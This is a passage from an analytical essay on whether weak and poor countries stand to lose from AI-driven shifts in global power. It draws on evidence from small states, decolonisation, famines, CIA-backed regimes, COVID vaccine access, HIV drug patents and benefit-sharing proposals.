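Population has one advantage over Beckley's index as a measure of power, because it is not calculated from income. But it misses most of what makes a government influential. Luxembourg has a vote in the European Union and Iceland belongs to NATO, so both can rely on much larger countries for things they could not get alone. Qatar gets influence from its gas. Nigeria has over 200 million people but less influence than several countries a tenth of its size. The tests therefore show that people in small countries do well, which is only partial evidence that people in weak countries do.

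Missing data may also bias the comparison. Easterly and Kraay had usable income figures for only 33 of the 55 states and territories with fewer than a million people. They can't tell which way this biases the result, since the places they left out include both rich Liechtenstein and poor Equatorial Guinea.

Comparisons of small and large states also miss countries that lost their independence. East Timor declared independence from Portugal in November 1975, and Indonesia invaded nine days later. East Timor's truth commission estimated that conflict between 1974 and 1999 killed at least 100,000 people through violence, hunger and illness. This is among the clearest cases of people suffering because their state was weak. But East Timor was under foreign rule for nearly all of the period from 1960 to 1995, so a comparison covering those years would leave it out or count it as part of Indonesia,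 a very large country.

Islands show the opposite kind of selection. In *The evolving story of sovereignty and economic development in small island economies*, Bertram (2026) counts 30 small islands among the world's 87 high-income economies and none among the 25 low-income ones. Many of the richest are not independent. In 1960, islands still tied to a larger country, such as Bermuda and Guadeloupe, already had two to three and a half times the average income of those now independent.

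Bertram and others once took this as evidence that independence made islands poorer by adding the costs of running a state and weakening their access to aid and foreign jobs. Bertram now rejects that explanation. Few income figures exist from before 1960, so researchers use imports per person instead. On that measure, weighted by population, the two groups were about level in 1900. The gap opened between the 1920s and the 1940s, before most of the islands became independent, and the groups have grown at similar rates since.

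One possible reason is that richer colonies had more leverage when they negotiated over their future, and used it to keep the ties they valued. Colonial powers may also have kept the territories that were worth most to them. Britain left what are now Kiribati and Tuvalu in the late 1970s, once the phosphate on one of the islands had run out, while France held on to New Caledonia, which has nickel. One exception is Nauru, which had plenty of phosphate but won independence despite strong Australian opposition.

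People in these territories can live well without a foreign policy or a vote at the IMF, but they are a poor model for Mali. Although Guadeloupe has little power as an island, its people are French citizens with enforceable rights in a powerful state. They can move to Paris and elect members of the French parliament.

### Famine and the end of colonial rule

British India had a very large population and no control over its own foreign policy. In 1943 a famine in Bengal killed between 2 and 3 million people. Japan had conquered Burma, which used to sell rice to India, and wartime spending had driven the price of rice far above what farm labourers could pay. British officials had also removed rice and boats from coastal districts so that a Japanese army could not use them. India's government, headed by a British viceroy, repeatedly asked London for grain, but the War Cabinet was short of ships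 and sent only part of the amount requested.

The economist Amartya Sen later argued that Bengal had more food in 1943, during the famine, than in 1941, when there was none. He blamed prices, wages and official failures more than the harvest, though some historians think the harvest was worse than he believed. Either way, Bengal's labourers were so poor that a rise in food prices could starve them, whoever governed. A government that needed their votes would have had a much stronger reason to control prices and move food early, but it would still have had to persuade Britain or the United States to provide ships.

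India has had no famine on that scale since independence in 1947. Sen gives much of the credit to elections and a free press, which make it dangerous for a government to let people starve. Independence alone does not prevent famine, as China shows. By 1959 China was a major military power that had fought the United States to a stalemate in Korea, and no foreign state could have forced disastrous policies on it. Yet over the next few years perhaps 30 million people died in a famine caused largely by its own government's policies, which its citizens could not stop.

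India was still weak abroad after independence. When the monsoon failed in 1965 and 1966, India depended on American wheat, and President Lyndon Johnson released the shipments a little at a time to press it to reform its farm policy and soften its criticism of the Vietnam War. This humiliated India's leaders, but most of the grain arrived, and deaths were far lower than in the Bengal famine of 1943.

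Famine is an extreme case. *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (Lee and Paine, 2017) examines broader changes in former Western European colonies that became independent between 1945 and 1989, comparing each territory with itself before and after independence. The average democracy score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.15 five years before independence to 0.30 at independence, then slipped to about 0.28 over the next ten years. Income, government revenue and the frequency of internal wars did not change systematically.

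A colony might become independent because its economy was already changing, which would distort the comparison. Lee and Paine therefore looked separately at colonies where the timing of independence depended mostly on events elsewhere, and found similar results. In 1960, for example, France gave independence to all 13 of its remaining sub-Saharan colonies with over a million people. They had voted to stay in the French empire only two years earlier, but the war in Algeria had changed French politics.

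This is good evidence for the view that power matters little. Independence gave governments control over their tariffs and a vote in the General Assembly, and average incomes followed much the same path as before. But Lee and Paine could have missed an effect large enough to matter. Their main estimate for income is almost exactly zero, but the margin of error runs from a loss of about 1.3% to a gain of about 1.4% in one year, and an effect of that size would build up over time. Income per person is also a bad measure of famine, because it does not count the dead and can rise when the poorest people die.

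The comparison also doesn't settle how colonial rule had already affected these countries, including through the transfers to Europe and low export prices that Nievas and Piketty simulate. Those effects depend on what would have happened otherwise, and Broadstreet's *How Colonialism Changed the World* lists several possibilities, including Europeans keeping to trading ports or another region doing the colonising. Independence alone would not make a colony rich if it had inherited mines, a few railways to the coast and hardly any secondary schools.

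### Governments that the CIA put in power

After independence, a stronger country could still influence who governed a weaker one. In *Commercial Imperialism?*, Berger, Easterly and colleagues (2013) used declassified documents and Cold War histories to record where and when the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) installed a leader or secretly helped one stay in power. They count Chile, for example, from 1964 to 1970, when the CIA backed Eduardo Frei, and from 1973 to 1988, under Augusto Pinochet, but not while Salvador Allende governed in between. Of 166 countries, 51 had at least one such period between 1947 and 1989.

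In those years a country's imports from the United States were nearly 30% higher. Its total imports did not change, so it was replacing goods from elsewhere with American ones. Its exports to the United States did not rise. The increase in imports was largest in goods that American companies were relatively bad at producing. It was larger where the government accounted for more of the economy, and close to zero where the government was smallest. Berger and colleagues conclude that governments that owed their position to the CIA bought American products they would not otherwise have chosen. American loans and grants explain at most 16% of the increase.

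Taxpayers in these countries probably got worse value, but the loss from this alone would have been small. If a country had been buying American goods worth 4% of its GDP, a 30% increase would shift another 1.2% of GDP to American suppliers. Berger and colleagues cite research finding that former African colonies paid their old rulers 20% to 30% extra for steel. If the additional American goods were overpriced by 25%, the country would lose about 0.24% of GDP a year.

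A foreign-backed change of government can do far more damage. In *The Consequences of CIA-Sponsored Regime Change in Latin America*, Absher, Grier and Grier (2024) studied five cases: Ecuador in 1963, Brazil, Chile and Bolivia in 1964, and Panama in 1981. They compared what happened in each country with an estimate of what would have happened without the CIA. After five years, income per person was on average 10% lower than that estimate. Freedom of expression, civil liberties and the rule of law had declined by 20% to 35%.

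Five cases are not many, and *The Economic Consequences of US Interventions*, which covers interventions between 1947 and 1989, reports no effect on income levels. The two results may be compatible. In most of the years in a dataset like that of Berger and colleagues, the CIA was supporting a government already in power, and propping up a ruler may disrupt an economy less than replacing one. That support could still harm people by keeping a bad ruler in office, but the harm would be hard to detect because nobody knows who would have governed instead.

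It isn't even clear that the United States gained commercially. Good Authority, a political science website, describes a study of 14 American-led regime changes in Latin America, based on trade records that go back to 1873. On average, trade between the United States and the target country fell by 45%. The study includes much older cases than Berger and colleagues do and counts trade in both directions, which may explain part of the disagreement. None of this research suggests that the target countries became richer.

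Weakness made these interventions possible, but it doesn't explain why the United States chose these countries. According to Absher and colleagues, the CIA worked to destabilise Latin American presidents who would not side with Washington over Cuba, even when they were not socialists. The countries it chose were richer and freer than others in the region that had coups in those years, so bad government doesn't explain the choice either. Their income per person in the year before was $4,109, compared with $3,196 in the others. Size didn't protect them, since Brazil, by far the largest country in Latin America, was among them.

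The CIA also needed local partners, and in most of these countries they were army officers. Costa Rica gave up a source of power abroad when it abolished its army, but it also removed the group most likely to carry out a coup against its elected government.

### Who got vaccines first

Poor countries were the last to get vaccines during the COVID-19 pandemic, though nobody set out to harm them. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) modelled 185 countries and territories, excluding China, over the twelve months after Britain gave the first vaccination outside a clinical trial on 8 December 2020. It also estimated how many more deaths vaccines would have prevented if every country had fully vaccinated 40% of its eligible population by the end of that period, which was close to a target set by the World Health Organization (WHO).

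| Income group | Fully vaccinated after one year | Deaths prevented per 10,000 people | Further deaths prevented at 40% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 66 | About 20 |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 37 | 51,000 |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 22 | 348,000 |
| Low | 3.6% | 2.7 | 200,000 |

Reaching the vaccination target would have saved about 600,000 lives beyond the 19.8 million that vaccines did save. In low-income countries, it would have more than doubled the number of deaths prevented.

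*Retrospectively modeling the effects of increased global vaccine sharing* (Moore, Hill and colleagues, 2022) estimates that if the same supply of vaccines had been shared so that every country vaccinated adults at the same rate from the start, about 1.3 million fewer people would have died by the end of 2021. Deaths would have been 39% lower in low-income countries and about 25% lower in lower-middle-income ones, but 22% higher in high-income countries if people there had not changed their behavior. Rich countries could have avoided much of this increase by lifting restrictions more slowly. If they had waited to share until they had vaccinated everyone over 40, most of the benefit would have been lost, because the virus would already have spread widely in poorer countries.

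These estimates are very uncertain. *Estimates of the Global Burden of COVID-19* calculates that 40% coverage would have prevented about another 5.2 million deaths in 2021, nearly nine times the figure from Watson and colleagues. Many poor countries don't register most deaths, so modellers have to estimate how many people died before they can estimate how many lives vaccines would have saved.

Money probably mattered more than weak governments' inability to bargain. Rich countries ordered doses before the trials had finished and could afford to lose money on vaccines that failed. Israel, with fewer than 10 million people, vaccinated faster than almost any other country because it paid a high price and offered the manufacturer data on the results. Nigeria, with over twenty times as many people, could not make a comparable offer.

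Some governments could stop vaccines from leaving the country, a power that money could not easily buy. India did this in the spring of 2021, when infections there surged. This helped Indians but hurt poorer countries that were relying on an Indian factory through COVAX, the international scheme for sharing vaccines. Watson and colleagues also note that drug companies did not fulfil their contracts with COVAX, and that some doses arrived close to expiry. According to *COVID-19 Vaccines*, the WHO's African region had received 625 million doses by June 2022, which was 40% of what it needed to vaccinate 70% of its people. Two thirds of those doses came from COVAX.

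*Estimating the impact of COVID-19 vaccine inequities* models 20 low- and lower-middle-income countries and helps separate the effect of getting vaccines late from the effect of getting too few. If these countries had started vaccinating as early as rich countries, with the same number of doses they actually received, between 6% and 50% of their COVID-19 deaths would have been prevented, depending on the country. If they had also vaccinated people as fast as rich countries did, the range would have been 54% to 94%. Vaccinating that fast would have required clinics, staff and refrigeration that many of these countries lacked, and people willing to take the vaccine. Watson and colleagues list hesitancy and poor delivery among the obstacles, and more influence abroad would have done little about either.

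Lack of leverage probably caused a substantial number of deaths, though fewer than the largest estimates. Governments with money could usually buy vaccines even without influence, but those with neither had to wait for doses that others were willing to spare.

### When weakness becomes costly

In 2010 Nicaraguan troops occupied a patch of wetland that Costa Rica claimed. Costa Rica had no army, so it went to the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court. In 2015 the court ruled that the land belonged to Costa Rica, and Nicaragua later paid the compensation it ordered. Nicaragua had won a much bigger case there in 1986, when the court ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels and mining Nicaraguan waters. The United States rejected the ruling and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

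Nicaragua had more to lose from ignoring the court than the United States did. Rules therefore protect weak countries best when the stronger state is only moderately stronger or has its own reasons to follow them. This is probably also true of the WTO rules that protect weak exporters. If frontier economies pulled much further ahead, this protection could weaken, because they would have less to fear from breaking the rules.

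Mauritius has been both prosperous and a victim. In 1965, three years before it became independent, Britain separated the Chagos Islands from it and paid it £3 million in return. Britain then removed the islands' whole population, between 1,500 and 2,000 people, so that the United States could build a military base on the largest island. Mauritius went on to grow rich by selling sugar, clothing and tourism to much larger economies. The islanders lost their homes and mostly ended up in poverty. They are too few to affect Mauritius's average income, so comparing small states by that measure does not show what happened to them.

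Weak countries have done well when they governed themselves securely, could sell abroad, had nothing a stronger state was determined to take, and did nothing it was determined to prevent. Good government can protect the first of these conditions from local threats, but the others depend largely on what stronger states want. Britain and the United States wanted one island from Mauritius and had no comparable reason to interfere in the rest of the country. Costa Rica sided with the United States for most of the Cold War, while the presidents the CIA helped remove had often refused to.

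AI could change what powerful states want from weak ones. A poor country with a vital mineral, a good site for data centres or close ties to a rival could become a target for interference, even as its share of world output shrank. The assets that gave it bargaining power would also give a frontier economy a reason to care who governed it. A country without such assets would be less likely to face a foreign-backed coup.

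## What reaches people whose governments have little leverage

People can gain a great deal from technology invented elsewhere, even if their government has little to offer in exchange. Antibiotics and mobile phones reached people in Mali because knowledge spread, prices fell, and money from aid donors and relatives abroad helped people pay for them, not because the government negotiated for them. If the benefits of AI arrive in the same ways, a government's loss of influence may matter much less to its people.

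People can benefit from cheaper imports without any agreement between governments. If a country spends 5% of its income on imported phones, solar panels and similar goods, and AI halves their price, its people can buy as much as before and have 2.5% of their income left over.

Remittances, the money that migrants send home, are less secure because they depend on other countries' visas. In Nepal they come to about a quarter of GDP. Tax Geek expects richer countries to admit fewer migrants as AI displaces their own workers. A commenter on the EA Forum essay expected these countries to admit more migrants at first, because AI would replace office workers before robots could build houses, and people who got rich from AI would want bigger houses. Both could be right if admissions rise first and then fall a decade or so later.

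### Who can use new knowledge, and when

A public good is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that it is hard to stop people from using it. Clean air is a common example. Knowledge is non-rival, since a factory in Hyderabad can use a drug recipe from Boston while Boston keeps using it. But the owner can often exclude people for years. A patent usually lasts 20 years from the application, a trade secret lasts until someone leaks it or works it out, and a paywall lasts as long as the publisher keeps it.

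Tax Geek expects much of the valuable information that AI produces to become public eventually, though not necessarily within the 10 to 20 years the essay covers. A single patent could outlast that period. If AI greatly speeds up invention and patents stay the same length, a larger share of the best drugs could be under patent at any given time.

A closed AI model is easier to protect than a drug. A rival chemist can buy a pill and analyse it, but the developer of a closed model keeps it on its own computers and sells only the answers. Open-weight models don't have this protection. It is often harder to restrict access to what people produce with AI. For example, a farmer who gets a weather forecast by text message can share it with the whole village. Such forecasts have raised crop yields in sub-Saharan Africa by up to 66%, according to Rethink Priorities.

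Free knowledge also has to address the problems these people face. Neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. Rethink Priorities expects companies that use AI to discover drugs to keep favouring diseases whose treatments have paying customers, unless their incentives change.

### HIV drugs around 2000

Effective combinations of HIV drugs reached rich countries in 1996. Four years later they still cost $10,000 to $15,000 per patient a year, and only one in a thousand Africans with HIV was getting them ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011, *Driving a decade of change*). AIDS was killing more than 8,000 people a day in developing countries (*Patent challenges in the procurement and supply of generic new essential medicines*).

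The drugs were cheap to make, and Indian companies knew how to make them. India did not grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, so these companies could legally copy the drugs and sell them wherever no patent applied. In early 2001 one of them, Cipla, publicly offered a three-drug combination for $350 a year, when the patent holders' lowest published price was about $1,000. Competition later lowered the price of basic treatment to $67. It is now as low as $37, according to *We're closer than ever to ending AIDS*, an article about the Global Fund, which pays for treatment in poor countries.

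Malawi has about a million people with HIV. At $10,000 per person, a year's drugs for all of them would cost $10 billion, close to the country's GDP. At $37 per person, they cost $37 million, or less than $2 per Malawian. Clinics, staff and tests cost money too, but the price of the drugs no longer makes treatment impossible.

Patents stood in the way in many other countries. Rich countries had pressed for the TRIPS agreement, which requires WTO members to grant 20-year patents on medicines. Many rich countries had only recently started doing so themselves, including Italy and Sweden in 1978 and Spain in 1992. TRIPS does let a government issue a compulsory licence, which allows another company to make a patented drug if it pays the patent holder. Canada had issued 613 such licences between 1969 and 1992. But when South Africa passed a law in 1997 to make medicines cheaper, 41 drug companies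 and their trade association sued its government. They dropped the case in April 2001 after an international outcry.

### The coalition at Doha

In November 2001, at a meeting in Doha, developing countries got every WTO member to agree that TRIPS should not stop governments from protecting public health. The WTO's *Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health* (2001) lets each country decide when to issue compulsory licences, and it allowed the poorest members to postpone drug patents until 2016.

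Most of these countries had very little power individually, but the WTO works by consensus, and rich countries wanted the Doha meeting to launch a new round of trade talks. Lewis reported for the science news site SciDev.Net that a failure to agree on medicines had threatened the whole meeting. *The Doha Declaration on the TRIPS Agreement and Public Health*, an article in a trade law journal, credits developing countries with forming a coalition and holding it together so that the United States and the European Union could not outmanoeuvre them. The United States was also badly placed to object because a few weeks earlier, during the anthrax attacks, it had threatened to override the German company Bayer's patent on an antibiotic.

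More than 60 developing countries later used the flexibility in TRIPS to buy generic HIV drugs on a large scale, and by about 2010 over five million people in the developing world were getting treatment. Doha, campaigning and aid all contributed. Patient groups in Thailand, Brazil, South Africa, India, Kenya and Uganda had joined forces with campaigners in rich countries when major donors and UN agencies still wanted to spend the money on prevention, according to *The first decade of antiretroviral therapy in Africa*. The Global Fund and the American programme PEPFAR then paid for much of the treatment.

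Most of the original patents would have expired by around 2012 anyway, so the coalition and the campaigners mainly made cheaper drugs available sooner. At 8,000 deaths a day, nearly 3 million people die in a year. Cheaper drugs could not have saved all of them, because many lived far from any clinic. But if a year's delay had caused even a tenth of those deaths, it would have killed almost 300,000 people.

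Malawi contributed little to this outcome but benefited from India's drug industry and the efforts of larger developing countries such as Brazil and South Africa. This complicates the argument that countries with little influence have little to lose. If AI weakened India's position in the next such dispute, Malawians could be worse off even if their own government's influence had hardly changed.

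The wait is now shorter for some drugs. Lenacapavir, an injection given twice a year, prevents nearly all HIV infections. Its American list price was about $28,000 a year when regulators approved it in 2025. Under an agreement between the Global Fund and the manufacturer, Gilead, it is the first HIV prevention product to reach poorer countries at the same time as rich ones. The Global Fund is providing about 500,000 person-years of the drug to South Africa in 2026 and 2027 at a subsidised $60 per person a year, according to *Optimising scale-up of injectable lenacapavir for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis in South Africa*. Six generic manufacturers have licences to make it. *Generic Lenacapavir HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis could be Produced for $25 Per Person* estimates that the price could be even lower if someone commits to buying enough for millions of people.

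Being poor can even help a country in such a case, because a company loses almost no profit by letting others sell cheaply in a place like Malawi. Brazil is richer and has much more influence, but the licences did not originally cover it, presumably because it is worth more as a customer. 't Hoen and colleagues likewise found that rich countries put the most pressure on middle-income countries not to use the flexibility in TRIPS.

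### What drug patents cost India

*Estimating the Effects of Global Patent Protection in Pharmaceuticals* (Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia, 2006) used Indian sales data from 1999 and 2000 to study the quinolones, a family of antibiotics. It estimated what would have happened if India had enforced the patents that applied in the United States and Indian copies had left the market. Without price controls, the foreign companies would have charged two to five times as much. Even if the government had frozen prices, India would have lost about $305 million a year. Only $50 million of this would have been Indian companies' lost profits. Patients would have borne most of the rest, because the Indian products were easier to find than the foreign ones.

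With prices frozen, the foreign companies would have gained $19.6 million. India could have paid them twice that amount to give up their patents and still have been about $265 million better off. The estimate leaves out any new drugs that patents might encourage, and the loss would shrink if foreign companies improved their distribution. On the other hand, it covers only one family of drugs.

The actual effect was much milder. *The Market Impacts of Pharmaceutical Product Patents in Developing Countries* (Duggan, Garthwaite and Goyal, 2014) followed about 1,000 drugs after India began granting patents in 2005, comparing those that received patents at different times. A patent raised prices by only 3% to 6% on average and had little effect on the quantity sold. Prices rose by about 20% for drugs that only one company made, which is probably a better guide to how patents affect the prices of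 new medicines.

Chaudhuri and colleagues may still have been right, because India adopted weaker patents than the ones they had modelled. Indian companies that already made a drug could keep making it if they paid a royalty. The government could also control prices or issue compulsory licences, and Duggan and colleagues think this threat alone may have restrained companies. Gilead, for example, planned to sell its hepatitis C cure for $900 in India, compared with $84,000 in the United States. So India limited the damage by using the flexibility TRIPS allowed, including a ten-year transition period. But Duggan and colleagues found little sign that the weaker patents led companies to bring new drugs to India any faster.

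### When richer buyers raise prices

Many people can use the same knowledge at once, but they have to compete for goods such as oil. If AI makes the countries leading in AI much richer, they may buy more food, energy and minerals and drive up prices for everyone else. Something similar happened in 2022, when European countries replacing Russian gas outbid Pakistan and Bangladesh for liquefied natural gas, and both countries had long power cuts.

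Suppose a rich country earns 90 and spends 10% of it on food and fuel, while a poor country earns 10 and spends 50%. Together they spend 9 + 5 = 14, which buys 14 units at a price of 1. The poor country imports all of its food and fuel. AI then quadruples the rich country's income to 360 but raises the poor country's by only 10%, to 11. If both still spend the same proportions, they now spend 36 + 5.5 = 41.5 on food and fuel. Other goods stay at the same price, so each country's real income changes by

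income multiple ÷ (price multiple)^(share of spending on food and fuel)

The result depends on how much the supply of food and fuel grows:

| Supply of food and fuel | Price | Real income of rich country (100 at start) | Real income of poor country (100 at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2.96 | 359 | 64 |
| Doubles | 1.48 | 385 | 90 |
| Triples | 0.99 | 400 | 111 |

World output grows in all three cases, but the poor country is worse off in the first two. It loses whenever its cost of living rises faster than its income. For small changes, this means that

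share of spending on scarce imports × percentage rise in their price > percentage growth in income

In this example, supply has to grow to about two and a half times its original level before the poor country breaks even.

The risk is much smaller if the poor country grows too. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, incomes after 20 years are 9.2 times today's level in frontier economies and 2.3 times in developing ones. Supply would then need to grow by only about 27% for the poor country to break even. The risk is therefore greatest for countries that import a lot of food and fuel and get little growth from AI. Countries that export food and fuel would gain from higher prices.

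The example probably exaggerates the effect on food, because people with four times the income don't eat four times as much. Energy is a bigger worry, since data centres and robots can use almost any amount of it. AI may also help people produce more food and energy.

Gas usually goes to whoever pays most, so more influence would not help a poor country much, though a well-connected government might get a long-term contract or an emergency loan. The harm comes from the country's falling share of the world's income, so it could lose out even if its diplomatic standing stayed the same.

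### Proposals for sharing the benefits

Some people want AI companies or their governments to share the gains deliberately. Under one proposal, the windfall clause, an AI company would promise to donate part of any extraordinarily large profits. Suppose the threshold is an annual profit of 1% of world output, or about $1.15 trillion today, and a company earns twice that and donates 20% of the excess. The donation would be $230 billion, slightly more than all official aid in 2024. Divided among the 5.4 billion people in developing countries outside China, it comes to about $43 each, or 1% of their average income. The promise is easy to make because a company owes nothing unless it becomes far more profitable than any company today, but a company that did become that profitable would be tempted to break it.

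Other proposals would share the technology itself. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres called for locked-in access for developing countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so any generous scheme to share computing would probably need at least one of them.

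The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI that would start with $1 billion to $3 billion and help countries with almost no AI capacity get basic computing power, data and skills. Even $3 billion is only about 55 cents per person in developing countries outside China, though the fund would concentrate on the poorest. Contributions would be voluntary. For example, technology companies might donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions.

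Guterres asked for the full $3 billion in February 2026, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) reported. In July he was still promising to present recommendations soon, according to Eastleigh Voice's *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*. His term ends this month. By July, more than 20 countries had offered training centres for a UN network.

Governments have made few other firm commitments. The declaration from February's AI summit in New Delhi, which 86 countries signed according to the newspaper Dawn, refers to voluntary and non-binding guidelines (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization. The AI 10 Billion Initiative, a project of the African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme, began moving into implementation in October with five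 countries (Whitehead, 2026). Some plans have no clear source of money. The United Nations complained of this in 2025 about several recent announcements, which together came to far more than its own proposed fund.

The United States seems unlikely to accept binding rules on sharing. In September its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026).

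Earlier sharing agreements give little reason for optimism. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, point out that poorer countries have provided genetic material for research but usually haven't received the resulting products, such as those developed for pandemics, despite several international agreements. They think a country with something to bargain with should take the lead, and suggest India, which is OpenAI's second-largest market. If they are right, even benefit-sharing depends partly on leverage.

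### What would make a promise credible

A weak country can't punish someone who breaks a promise to it the way a strong country can, so it needs another reason for the promise to hold. One solution is for the donor to hand over the benefit at the start. A donor government can stop paying for computing time in a foreign data centre whenever it likes, but it can't easily take back a published drug formula or a nurse's training.

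Another is to make the promise to someone who can enforce it. Vaccine bonds work this way:

1. Donor governments make legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years.
2. The World Bank arranges for investors to buy bonds backed by those pledges.
3. The money from the bonds goes to Gavi, an organisation that buys vaccines for poor countries.
4. The donors' later payments repay the investors.

A donor that stopped paying would default on a legal obligation that investors rely on, which could damage its reputation as a borrower, and the children would already have their vaccines. The bonds nearly doubled Gavi's funding in the first five years it used them, and the United Nations suggests copying the model for AI. However, the bonds have to pay investors interest, and nothing obliges a donor to make another pledge when the first one ends.

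The windfall clause would be harder to secure. A company could write it into a contract with a charity that had the right to sue. But the company might move its profits elsewhere, or its home government might tax them first or forbid the transfer. A company that earned 2% of world output would also have far more money for lawyers and lobbying than any charity. Starting the payments at a much lower threshold would help, because a charity that already received money every year would quickly notice if the payments stopped and could sue before the company became so powerful.

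HIV treatment supports both the view that benefits spread by default and the view that they depend on goodwill. In January 2025 the United States froze most of its foreign aid, and some HIV clinics in Africa closed within days. The price of the drugs did not go back up, because Indian manufacturers could still make them. A government that could afford $37 per patient could keep buying them, but patients who relied on an American-funded clinic had to find another one or go without treatment. Likewise, a village health worker could keep using an AI model after its donor withdrew only if the model ran on a local computer.

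## Whether countries with little influence have little to lose

Malawi's own influence did little to lower the price of its HIV drugs, so one might think the country could lose that influence without much harm. Tax Geek tentatively concludes the same about the Global South as a whole, because it already has so little influence.

How much a loss of influence would harm a country's citizens depends on how their welfare changes with its influence. In a weak country, a little influence might make a great difference or none, so weakness alone doesn't show that the country has little to lose.

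A country with a low representation ratio can still have a lot of power to lose. The ratio measures votes per person, but a government's ability to refuse a demand depends on its total power. Luxembourg's ratio at the IMF is more than 200 times India's, yet India has roughly nine times as many votes, and other governments would find India far harder to coerce.

### Three ways welfare could depend on power

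Suppose a country's share of world power falls by three-quarters, from 4% to 1%. Power has no natural unit, so the country's share of world output can serve as a rough stand-in. In Latham-Proença's central scenario, developing countries lose about three-quarters of their share of output.

In the simplest case, every percentage point of power adds the same amount to welfare. Falling from 4% to 1% then reduces welfare as much as falling from 40% to 37%. But a country with 4% can lose at most four points, which limits its total loss.

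Losing a given amount of influence might instead do the most harm in countries that have little to begin with. If welfare rises with the logarithm of influence, every halving of influence reduces welfare by the same amount. A country whose share falls from 4% to 1% would then lose as much welfare as one whose share falls from 40% to 10%, because both shares halve twice. This could happen if governments used their influence for the most important things first, so that as it shrank they gave up minor things, such as a committee chair, long before major ones, such as a border.

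In the last case, a state whose power falls below a threshold can no longer refuse terms or deter interference. If the threshold is 2%, the country loses all the benefit of its power when it falls from 4% to 1%. If the threshold is 5%, the country loses nothing, because it was already too weak to refuse terms or deter interference.

The table compares these cases. The units of welfare are arbitrary, and crossing a threshold costs 3 of them.

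| Change in share of power | Constant effect | Largest at the bottom | Threshold at 2% | Threshold at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 37% | 3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% to 1% | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 1% to 0.25% | 0.75 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Tax Geek's conclusion holds for a country below the threshold. It also roughly holds if the effect of influence on welfare is constant and the country has so little influence that losing all of it would do little harm. It fails if the effect is largest for the countries with the least influence.

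Nobody has measured the real curve, and it probably differs between kinds of power. Votes clearly work by thresholds, since a small bloc either can or can't change the result. War often does too. Leicht imagines an eighteenth-century society that didn't industrialise and instead kept slowly improving its sailing ships. Its navy would have been better every year, but useless once it met steel-hulled steamships. Bargaining over prices is more gradual, because a slightly weaker country usually gets a slightly worse deal.

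A real country also faces many thresholds at once. It may need little power to keep a neighbour's trawlers out of its waters, more to resist a patent rule, and far more to ignore American controls on chips. As its share of world power falls, it loses these abilities one by one. The combined curve is steepest at the bottom if most of the abilities that matter to its people need only a little power, but if most need a lot, weak countries lost them long ago. The disagreement over the argument's third step is largely about which of these is true.

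### Trading power for income

A country that falls behind may still get richer, so the loss of power has to be set against a gain in income. A simple formula for doing this is

welfare = ln(income) + b × ln(power)

where b is the importance of power relative to income. If income doubles while power falls to a quarter, welfare changes by

ln 2 − b × ln 4 = ln 2 × (1 − 2b)

This is positive only if b is below 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the loss of power cancels the gain in income.

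The formula is only an illustration, and nobody has measured b, but it helps show what different opinions about power imply. Losing three quarters of a country's power would be as bad as losing 1.4% of its income if b were 0.01, 13% if b were 0.1, and 50% if b were 0.5. Power seems unlikely to matter half as much as income to most people, given how well small states do and how little average incomes changed after colonies became independent.

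But even if b were only 0.01, the harm across all developing countries outside China would be equivalent to losing more than a million lives a year, by Coefficient Giving's valuation.

In Latham-Proença's central scenario, developing countries are worse off than today after 20 years only if b exceeds about 0.7, and after 10 or 25 years only if it exceeds about 1. The threshold is lowest at 20 years because frontier economies have pulled far ahead by then, while developing countries have only begun to benefit from AI. Compared with a world in which AI reached them without delay, developing countries have both less income and less power, so there is no trade-off between the two.

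The formula has two weaknesses. First, it can count the same harm twice. If losing power forces a country to accept worse prices or more expensive loans, its income already reflects that, so the second term should cover only what income misses, such as physical safety or a say in the rules. Second, the logarithm implies that people whose government has no power at all are infinitely badly off, which is not true of people in Guadeloupe, an overseas department of France. Using a logarithm means assuming that a country's last bit of power is very valuable, which is the point in dispute.

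### What India and Mali have at stake

India produces a little under 4% of the world's output at market exchange rates, and Mali produces about 0.02%. Suppose each lost three quarters of its share. Both would lose the same amount of welfare if welfare depends on the logarithm of a country's share, but India would lose nearly 200 times as much as Mali if every percentage point has the same effect. In that second case, if each percentage point of world power were worth as much as 10% of income, which is surely too high, India's loss would be like losing about a quarter of its income and Mali's like losing 0.15%.

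India has crossed some thresholds within living memory. It depended on American wheat in 1966 but no longer does, and it now exports more rice than any other country, so nobody can pressure it by withholding food. It wrote a weaker patent law than rich countries wanted. When the United States imposed an extra 25% tariff in August 2025 over India's purchases of Russian oil, India kept buying the oil for months. A country with a much smaller economy would have found that harder.

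India is a poor example of a country with little to lose. Its nuclear weapons should hold their value better than its trade, because deterring an invasion doesn't require a large share of world output. That could change if AI made it possible to find and destroy the weapons or intercept them. India's voters can also remove a government that wastes its influence abroad, so if selectorate theory is right, more of what the country gains from that influence should reach ordinary people.

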